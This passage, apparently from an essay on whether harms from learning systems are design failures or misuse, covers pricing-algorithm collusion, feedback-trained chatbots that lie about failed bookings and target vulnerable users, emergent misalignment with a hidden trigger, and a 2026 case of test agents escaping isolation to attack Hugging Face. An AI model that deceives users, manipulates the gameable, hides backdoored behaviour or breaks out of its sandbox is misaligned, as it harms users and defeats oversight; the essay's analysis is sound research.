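Shops that agree to keep prices up harm their customers and break competition law. In the *Topkins* case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. That is clearly misuse of pricing software. It is less clear whether it is misuse when the programs arrive at high prices by themselves.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program's objective was its own profit, with future profit counting somewhat less than present profit. The learning mechanism was Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for every situation $s$ and price $a$. The situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged recently. After each round the program updates one entry:

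$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just made, $s'$ the new situation, $\delta$ the weight on the future and $\alpha$ the speed of learning. If an entry is 20, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.9, the profit is 5 and the highest entry for the new situation is 30, the entry becomes $18 + 0.1 \times 32 = 21.2$. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but occasionally tries a random price.

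The programs did not communicate and were given no information about the market or collusion. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. Prices typically settled somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the level economists expect when sellers compete one round at a time. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

The prices stayed high because undercutting set off a price war. When one program undercut the other, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each seller earns 10 a day at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that day but only 4 a day during the three-day price war that follows. It makes 28 over the four days instead of 40. A program that remembers recent prices and gives enough weight to future earnings can learn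 by trial and error that it earns less overall by undercutting.

The most obvious objection is that learning to collude takes too long. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the figure at about one million rounds, or about 114 years in a market where prices change once an hour. But when the same paper tested more advanced learning algorithms in the same simplified market, some runs reached collusive prices much faster.

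Other critics doubt that the simulated market resembles a real one. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the evidence from Calvano and colleagues "weak positive". It also described an experiment in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, and collusion learned in training can break down when the programs move to a different market. The paper adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

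Researchers also disagree about whether the programs collude or merely fail to learn. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that rest on a threat of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses programs that have too little memory to make threats but still end up with high prices if they explore too little. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives an explicit positive probability that Q-learning firms lock in high prices forever, with no shared data and no instruction to collude. A regulator who tested for punishment could miss these programs.

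Whether pricing algorithms colluded matters a great deal in competition law, but customers pay the same price either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that the high prices themselves do the harm, whatever strategy produced them, but reasonably warns against calling every high algorithmic price collusion. A requirement on pricing software could still address the price level without anyone first having to decide whether the software colluded.

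The best evidence from real markets comes from petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study in which stations that adopted algorithmic pricing software raised their margins only where they had competitors. If the software had only been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The pattern doesn't show how, because firms rarely disclose what their software does.

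Language models have reopened the question of how quickly pricing programs could come to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that a Q-learning program often needs long training, during which a competitor may exploit it, whereas a language model can take instructions in ordinary language and work in many different markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews simulations in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several markets between them without messaging each other. It also covers research from 2026 in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents.

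Most such experiments pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Real firms use different models and prompts, update them at different times and have different information. The paper examines whether collusion survives those differences. Until that is known, we can't assume that real shops would reach the simulated prices.

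More exploration is the remedy with the most direct experimental support, but no firm that cares only about profit would choose it. Trying random prices costs a seller money and makes the market more competitive, which lowers what the seller earns. The requirement to explore would therefore have to come from outside the firm. *Learning to Charge More* mentions one proposal, a statistical audit in which a regulator checks the data that pricing programs collect for signs that the programs could plausibly be competing.

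### Users who change to suit the score

A news feed can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by making its readers easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses theCONCEPT in its title for changes that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. Such changes can be good. People buy collision alarms, for example, to make collisions rarer. The paper calls it cheating when a news feed gets clicks by narrowing its readers' interests, but nobody had specified how the feed was supposed to get them.

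They built a very simple test for this. In each round a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it represents a system that gives up accuracy now to change its users for later gain. The designers therefore set the learner to count only the present reward, and on its own it learned to defect, as intended.

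Then they added population-based training, a common technique in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. The learners often came to cooperate. Each still optimized only its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores when copying took place. The performance measure had not changed. Even without this technique, Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs.

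In a toy news feed, the same technique made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The readership usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the simulated readers to react to what they saw, so some change was expected. The technique increased that change, but only for learners that were more than 60% accurate.

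As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from a change it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, though up to 20% cooperation remained in some small populations. It did not work well in the news feed. The researchers also warn that a designer who removes a system's incentive to change people's preferences shouldn't give it an incentive to keep them fixed, because good arguments and evidence change preferences too.

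Krueger and colleagues conclude that performance measures are incomplete specifications because they state an end without specifying the means. The choice of learning algorithm partly determines which means the system will find. An engineer who changes the training method to save time may therefore change how the product affects its users, even if every written requirement stays the same.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a setup closer to a product. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel booking, politics, and whether to try something harmful.

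Bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad news a thumbs down. Nobody in the experiment asked the chatbot to lie, and customers aren't misusing a booking assistant when they approve of a booking that seems to have worked.

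A chatbot can learn to harm a few easily influenced users even when most users are sensible. In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Each conversation included background information, written by another language model, that hinted at the user's character. The chatbot learned to recognise the gameable users from these hints, and behaved badly only with them.

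The majority's preferences don't protect other users from a chatbot that can adapt to each person. Suppose that 2 users in 100 reward encouragement with +1 and punish a warning with −1, and that the other 98 do the reverse. A chatbot that warns everyone scores 0.96 on average, while one that can tell the users apart and gives each what they reward scores 1. A chatbot with a single setting for everybody has to go with the majority, but the ability to adapt, which companies sell as personalisation, lets it satisfy the majority and still exploit the rest.

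The remedies only partly worked. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in several settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users.

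No real people took part, and the simulated users may have been easier to please than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the result requires only a small minority of users to reward the wrong thing, which seems likely for a product with millions of users. More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured an effect of stored user profiles, which suggests that current models respond to who is asking. It does not show that any company's training has taught a chatbot to pick out vulnerable people.

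### From the laboratory to deployed systems

In each of these cases, the objective omits something that matters to the residents of a district, the women who never see a job, the shoppers, or the user who will regret the advice. Harming them does not lower the system's score, so people can cause harm while following the instructions. Terms of use that forbid malicious or careless behaviour do not prevent this harm, because nobody has violated them.

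However, better learning would not help equally in all these cases. The patrol software goes wrong because it has too little data about places where nobody patrols, and discounting partly corrects for that. A pricing program that keeps prices high is meeting its objective, because high prices earn its owner more, and so is a chatbot whose flattery gets thumbs up. In such cases a more capable learner may find the harmful solution sooner. The faster algorithms in the pricing simulations and the 60% threshold in the news feed both suggest this, although neither comes from a deployed product.

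The advertising results apply most directly to deployed systems, because Ali and colleagues measured a working platform with real users. Higher margins have been found at real petrol stations, but they have not been linked to any particular learning mechanism. The policing simulations use real records but simulate the patrols. The 2025 update to GPT-4o confirms that excessive sycophancy can reach a chatbot used by millions, but not that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users.

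This uncertainty exists partly because the companies that run these systems hold the data. Ali and colleagues had to buy advertisements and hide pictures in white squares because they could not look inside Facebook's system. Calvano and colleagues built their own market partly because firms keep their pricing software private. Williams and colleagues note that only the company that trained a system can use the most promising check for targeted manipulation, which is inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. The operator of a learning system is therefore often the only party in a position to find these harms, even though it may not intend any of them.

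## Can harms be sorted into design failures and misuse?

People who work on AI risk have mostly sorted harms into accidents and misuse. This division only loosely matches the one between design failures and misuse, partly because the meaning of "accident" has changed.

### From careless developers to blameless ones

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that arises when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make some other mistake in building the system. They set out five research problems, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example. If its objective covers only dirt, the robot may knock over a vase on its way, or cover a mess so that its camera no longer sees it. The objective may also be impractical for people to check often. The robot may break things as it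 tries out new actions during learning, and it may later meet conditions unlike those it trained in. All five are problems for the developer to fix, so in 2016 "accident" meant roughly the same as "design failure".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a second definition of an accident from the same authors, in which a designer has an objective or task in mind but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, no developer could call a chatbot's flattery unexpected, so sycophancy no longer counts as an accident under this definition, though it still does under the first for as long as the objective is wrong.

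*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines "accident" more narrowly still, as an unintentional failure that happens even though developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. It defines misuse as deliberate harm by people, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly acting against its developers' intent. A company that skips a safety test to meet a launch date fits none of these categories, because its practices were not reasonable, it did not mean harm, and its system need not have knowingly acted against its intent. This gap is probably large, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself criticizes AI developers because they often "move fast and break things", as makers of consumer software do.

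### Harms that one careful person could not prevent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Analysts who stop there tend to recommend ethical guidelines, restricted access, punishment or more careful engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them also to ask whether the risk would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. If someone else in the same position would have done much the same, the cause is structural, meaning it lies in the incentives and surroundings. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

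Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Pricing programs that settle on high prices fit this description quite well. A shop owner who installed a program that competed harder on price would earn less, and her rivals would have no reason to copy her.

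Their other main example fits less well. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed somebody, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

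The incentives explain why the engineers made that decision, and changing them might prevent many similar ones. But it was still a design decision, and a requirement that the brake stay on would have prevented this crash, whatever the chief executive thought of the unit. Structural causes are therefore reasons why people build or use things badly, rather than a third category alongside design failures and misuse. A regulator can address those causes and set design requirements at the same time.

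### What the pair hides and what it still separates

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting AI's existential risks ("x-risks"), such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. Krueger, who had led the news-feed experiments described earlier, expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because other people bear much of the risk. He thinks that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

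He used a slide on legal notions of culpability to illustrate the cases in between. Lawyers commonly distinguish harm someone sought, harm they knew would follow as a side effect, harm they knowingly risked, harm they should have foreseen, and harm nobody could have foreseen. It would be absurd to say the chatbot company sought the harm, and it is no longer believable that nobody could have foreseen it. Which of the other three categories applies depends on what the company knew about its users when it launched, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes any of them well.

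Several replies in the same thread disagree about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded much more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety specialists are dropping the word because it seems to excuse drivers. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will just tell developers to be more careful, without changing the incentives.

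That part of the argument is mostly about terminology. Byrnes asked a more substantial question, which was how else to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume any talk of danger is about the second case, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Rob Bensinger drew the line between bad outcomes that the developers intended and those they did not. He would count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, because the dictator's goals no longer matter once he can't achieve them.

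This distinction is real, and it matters in practice because somebody who wants to cause harm will look for a way around each safeguard, while the man with the street lights will not try to defeat a filter he doesn't know about. Krueger answered that intentions are unclear at the edges. He asked whether "intend" covers only what someone sought or also what they could predict, and suggested that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes conceded that a war between two AI-equipped armies could kill everybody without being either an accident or misuse in his sense, and agreed that the two categories are a poor way to divide up the risk of extinction.

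Whether somebody wanted a harm is also a different question from whether the use fitted the system's purpose, and people who say "misuse" often mean both at once. The two questions give four kinds of case:

| | Nobody wanted the harm | Somebody wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use within the intended purpose | A general assistant agrees with a man's delusion | A landlord keeps a group from seeing a flat, with an exclusion option that the advertising platform offers |
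| Use outside the intended purpose | A man asks an office-writing chatbot whether he still needs his medication | A relative has the chatbot write messages that feed the man's fears |

Only the relative's case is misuse in every sense. The landlord does harm deliberately, but the platform could prevent it by removing an option from its product. The man with the medication question is technically misusing the chatbot, but threatening to punish him would achieve nothing.

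### Where companies file manipulation

When a chatbot changes people's beliefs for the worse, whether the harm counts as a design failure or as misuse depends heavily on the classification used. OpenAI's Model Spec lists three kinds of risk. The model may pursue the wrong goal, for example because it misunderstood the task or followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. It may understand the task but carry it out badly, for example by giving a wrong dose. Or it may do harm by obeying a user who asks for something harmful. Because the Model Spec forbids sycophancy, OpenAI has to correct a chatbot that confirms a delusion. Even the third kind of risk is partly a design matter, because OpenAI requires the model to refuse some requests.

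In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from new capabilities. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion risks through the Model Spec and its usage policies. This divides responsibility between the people who train its models and its customers.

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to the safety of advanced AI sorts risks into four categories, and *Risk Areas*, a summary of them, gives a main driver for each. In misuse, the user is an adversary who instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it, because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from incentives and culture in settings with many agents, where no single agent is at fault. The categories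 group harms that similar countermeasures would address, which is a better basis for sorting than blame.

Even so, they don't settle how to classify a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to flatter a few easily influenced users. The flattery is misalignment if the chatbot knows that its developer wouldn't approve, and a mistake if it doesn't. To choose a countermeasure on this basis, an engineer would need to find out what the chatbot knows, which is hard, and changing the ratings that led it to flatter may be enough in both cases.

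DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which the company must take extra precautions, adds a third possibility. Since September 2025, it has classified harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, as a capability level under misuse. A test for this ability would detect a dangerous model regardless of who prompted the manipulation. But the precautions for misuse mainly guard against people who make harmful requests or try to steal the model, and nobody asked Williams and colleagues' chatbot to manipulate its users.

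The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses influence and manipulation under malicious use, and the effects of companion chatbots under systemic risks to human autonomy. A man who slowly comes to rely on a chatbot instead of his friends' judgement would therefore appear in a different chapter from a man whom a fraudster deceives with the same chatbot. The police and whoever controls access to the chatbot would deal with the fraudster. Governments are the natural ones to address systemic risks, and it can be easy to overlook the objective the provider chose for the chatbot.

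### What incident counts can show

Counting incidents does not settle the relative size of the two problems, because misuse is more than three times as common as system failure in one count and slightly less common in another. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. They put 3,828, or 43%, under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under AI system safety, failures and limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven domains for 869 incidents and put just over 22% and 24% in those two domains.

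Much of the difference may come from where the incidents were found. Rao and colleagues used a January 2025 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors review each submission. Allmendinger and colleagues added a second curated collection and an OECD monitor that groups news reports automatically. The monitor supplied 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents. Their count also runs twenty months longer. The published shares do not separate the effect of the newer incidents from that of the extra source.

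Selection can even reverse the order of misuse and system safety within a single dataset. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to a listed company's filings, so that they could compare incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors. In this subset, misuse falls from 43% to 8% of incidents and system safety rises from 13% to 30%. The main reason is that a scam with a cloned voice often has no identifiable company behind it, while a car that crashes has a known manufacturer. Of the 3,828 misuse incidents, 1,706 have no provider or deployer on record.

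The coding rules matter at least as much. Allmendinger and colleagues gave their coder, a large language model, a list of rules for close calls, and the first is to ask who drove the harm. If a person deliberately used AI to harm, the incident goes under misuse, and if the system failed on its own, it goes under misinformation or system safety. A later rule puts attacks on an AI system under privacy and security. In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. That incident went under privacy and security, so it is not part of the 43%, even though the hackers abused the chatbot on purpose.

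So the headline figure measures deliberate harm, with a few exceptions, rather than use outside the intended purpose. The codebook has a separate label for that, based on the definitions in European law. The coder first writes down what the provider says the system is for, then judges whether the use that led to the harm fell within that purpose. Harm from errors, bias or design during ordinary use counts as within the purpose. A system that worked as designed counts as misused if somebody used it for another purpose. The coder also records whether the deployer, a user or an outsider did this, but leaves it to lawyers to decide whether the misuse was foreseeable.

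The two labels can disagree in both directions. An app whose only function is to undress people in photographs counts as misuse in the first scheme, because somebody uses it to harm a particular victim. The second scheme counts this use as within the app's purpose, because the app is evidently made for it, and better policing of users would miss the obvious remedy. Conversely, the harm to the man who takes medical advice from an office-writing chatbot is overreliance in the first scheme and misuse in the second. Allmendinger and colleagues' paper gives no totals for the purpose label, although their codebook requires it for every incident and their released data include it. Those totals would be better evidence on the dispute between the framings than the 43% figure.

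According to the AI Incident Database's discussion of matching incidents to deployed systems, incident reports describe what failed but mostly leave out what the system was for. Under the codebook, a coder cannot answer "unclear" merely because nobody stated the purpose, so the coder often has to infer it.

The coding was consistent. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That shows two readers can apply the same rules, but not that the rules divide harms in the right place, and Rao and colleagues found a case where they don't. When they tested their own classifier on the MIT repository's list of risks, it labeled "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators" as misuse, while the repository's human labels put it under system safety. Rao and colleagues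 did not count such disagreements as clear errors, because the categories overlap.

Tags for intent have the same problem. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* marked 51% of incidents as intentionally caused, and a later version marked about half. The repository's taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That would include cases where a company knows its chatbot harms some users but keeps it running for the revenue. Krueger thought that dividing harms into accidents and misuse hid such cases.

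Any count also gives each event the same weight. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or a continuous episode as one incident, and count the same kind of harm by different actors separately. Ten fraudsters who each clone a voice therefore make ten incidents, while one update that makes a chatbot flatter millions of people makes one. All these databases depend largely on news reports. A woman who never saw a job advertisement has nothing to tell a journalist, so some of the harms that best fit the design framing are the least likely to appear. The counts establish that deliberate harm, most of it fraud and manipulation, is common, but not what share of harm a better design would have prevented.

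### Three cases that resist sorting

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to sound like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016 and invited people to talk to it. Some users set out to make it abusive. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Many of the worst messages were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat. Microsoft published little about how the rest came about, so it is hard to say how much Tay had learned.

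Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft's research division, gave both explanations in one post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users and took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee it. Both explanations seem right. Tay was an accident by Byrnes's test, which depends on what the people who switched the system on wanted. Some users wanted the abuse, but Microsoft did not. A coder using Allmendinger and colleagues' rules could justify classifying the incident as misuse, as an attack on the system, or as exposure to toxic content.

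Even if both labels fit Tay, the design was easier to fix than the misuse. Microsoft could hardly have screened everybody on Twitter, and by the time it banned a user, Tay would already have learned from them. But it could have removed the repeat function and stopped Tay from learning from strangers' messages until somebody had checked them. When a system learns its behaviour from its users, hostile users are part of the conditions it has to work under, so a specification for Tay should have covered them.

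In emergent misalignment, the developers' intentions are hard to classify. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave dangerous advice or answers such as that AI should enslave humans about 20% of the time. The original model never did.

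A control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so what the model learned depended on what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote the code. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

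Suppose a customer fine-tunes a rented model on insecure code in this way. If he wanted a tool that plants security flaws, he misused the fine-tuning service, but he never asked for a model that recommends enslaving people. If he merely collected his code carelessly, he used the service as offered. The training data and the resulting model could be identical in the two cases. His motives matter to anyone deciding whether to punish him, but they don't help the company that owns the original model, which can protect the public only by testing the models its fine-tuning service produces. Betley and colleagues worked with test questions and harmed no one, so it remains uncertain how often this happens to customers who don't know their data are bad.

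In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.) About a week later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Globaia, which keeps a public record of AI incidents, classes the break-in as an incident rather than a hazard in the OECD's terms, because the agents compromised real systems. The OECD's definition covers harm before release and harm from several AI systems interacting, and this case involved both.

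No person ordered the attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it wanted them to attack something, but not another company. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' records and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

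The misuse framing barely applies here, because there was no outside user. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, and it used the agents for what the test was meant to measure. In DeepMind's scheme, the intrusion is misalignment if the agents knew that OpenAI did not intend it, a mistake if they didn't, and perhaps a structural risk because so many of them acted together. Whichever label applies, OpenAI controlled the quality of the isolation, the scoring and the limits on what the agents could reach. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026), the company afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

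## Who should answer for what a system has learned?

OpenAI seems to be the only party that should answer for the Hugging Face break-in. The maker of a consumer chatbot chose its objective but has less control over what the system learns, because millions of strangers supply the conversations and no employee reads most of them. Legal liability aside, both the maker and the users can offer a serious moral defence.

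### The case against the maker

The company, not the man with the street lights, chose what to reward and whose feedback to collect. This is a good argument for holding the company responsible, but only for the system's tendencies. By rewarding approval, the company made flattery more likely in general, but it did not choose the particular reply the man got that night. A critic who wants to hold it responsible for that reply has to show that it could have known the system would give such replies.

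The number of users makes this fairly easy to show. Suppose a chatbot endorses a dangerous delusion in one conversation out of 100,000. Someone starting a conversation has almost no reason to expect it. But if the company hosts $n$ conversations, each with the same independent risk $p$, the chance of at least one such case is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each conversation has a probability $p = 0.00001$ of going wrong, the company should expect about ten cases in a million conversations, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 22,000. It can be practically certain that some conversations will go wrong, though it can't tell which ones.

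A company can foresee a harm without being at fault for it. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars next year, and most of us don't blame them merely for selling cars, but we do expect them to have taken reasonable precautions. A company that could foresee a harm therefore can't say that it had no way of knowing, and it still has to show that it did enough to prevent it.

The company is also the only party that can see the pattern, because one strange reply looks like a fluke to a single user. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar imbalance between professionals and their clients. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, must act in the interest of a person who has entrusted them with power but can't specify in advance everything the fiduciary should do. Users of AI systems can't specify this either, and most of them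 never read the terms they accept. A system that learns to get clicks on advertisements can also learn to present its interface so that people consent without understanding, although nobody designed it to. A company that cites its terms of use in its defense may be relying on this kind of consent.

The comparison with a doctor is imperfect, and Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems should carry fiduciary duties. A doctor knows each patient, but a company with millions of users would have to scan private conversations to learn as much about them, and many would object. Yet a company that trains on rated conversations already searches them for signs of approval, so privacy is a weak reason not to search them for harm. And if people blamed makers only for harms the makers knew about, makers would have a good reason not to look for them.

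### The case for leaving it to users

No company can list everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot. A nurse and somebody in despair may send identical questions about the dangerous dose of a painkiller. The argument for making users responsible is strongest in cases like this, where the harm depends on something only the user knows. It is weaker when a chatbot flatters its users, because a company can require it not to confirm false beliefs without anticipating each one.

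Users generally know their own circumstances better than a company does. But the man with the street lights is badly placed to judge whether his belief is a delusion, because his illness affects that judgement.

Another argument is that adults may take risks with their own lives. Someone who wants a chatbot that always agrees with him should perhaps be able to have one, just as he may choose flattering friends. This assumes that he knows what he is choosing and that he alone bears the risk. The neighbours who supposedly signal to the man through the street lights may also be at risk, and they never agreed to it.

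Children are the usual exception, but restrictions have drawbacks even for them. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI. They cite earlier online safety researchers who argued that restrictive measures undermine young people's autonomy and trust. They also cite work suggesting that systems which protect the most vulnerable users tend to be safer for everyone. Most of the risks in the reviewed studies had only proposed remedies, few of which researchers had tested, so there is little direct evidence of how much safety young people gain from a given loss of freedom.

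Restrictions also burden many people because of a few. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous and that a filter catches two thirds of them, about the share that the best moderation system caught in young people's chats in a 2025 study that Saha and colleagues describe. If the filter also stops 1% of the harmless conversations, it interrupts 9,999 of those to catch 67 dangerous ones. That may be acceptable if the interruption is a helpline number that people can scroll past, but it would be outrageous if the company closed their accounts. Design changes, such as making the chatbot more argumentative, can be just as blunt. The objection is therefore a good one against crude measures of either kind, but it does not show that users should answer for the harm.

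### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took the main aim of accident law to be reducing the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This generally means that the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost should bear the cost of it. The same test can guide a moral argument, and it doesn't require settling who deserves blame.

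The answer can change when a system keeps learning. A spam filter used by 1,000 offices might hide some genuine invoices, costing each office \$500 a year in late fees. If the maker has frozen the filter, every copy makes the same mistake. The maker can correct it for \$20,000, or \$20 an office, whereas checking junk folders would cost each office \$100 in staff time, so the maker is clearly the cheapest avoider.

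Now suppose each copy keeps learning from its own office. In one office, a clerk marks a supplier's newsletters as junk, and the filter learns to hide the supplier's invoices too. Another office's filter learns a different mistake. The maker would have to inspect every copy without knowing which messages each office wants, at perhaps \$300 an office. An office can still check its own junk folder for \$100, so the office is now the cheapest avoider.

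If the maker pools the clicks from all the offices to train one shared filter, the maker should probably answer for its mistakes again. A mistake can again reach everyone, and only the maker can see all the clicks and correct it in one place. So who can see and change what a system has learned matters more than whether it is still learning. Even when each office has its own filter, the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply may need somebody else's help. For example, the maker could cut the cost of checking from \$100 to \$10 by sending a weekly list of hidden messages from known suppliers.

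A warning to chatbot users takes only one line of text, but it is the easiest precaution only if it works. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, even a perfectly rational user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could spiral into a false belief. The man with the street lights would also have to overcome his illness, which is not easy by any reasonable estimate.

The test can also produce unfair answers. It might cost less for women to look for job advertisements elsewhere than for a platform to change how it delivers them, but that would be a poor reason to put the burden on the women. Real costs are also usually harder to establish than the invented figures used here.

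### Matthias's responsibility gap

The arguments so far assume that somebody should answer for the harm. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with learning machines there may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can no longer predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
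3. Its operator cannot do so either, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to learn.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias thought that the manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from maker to operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

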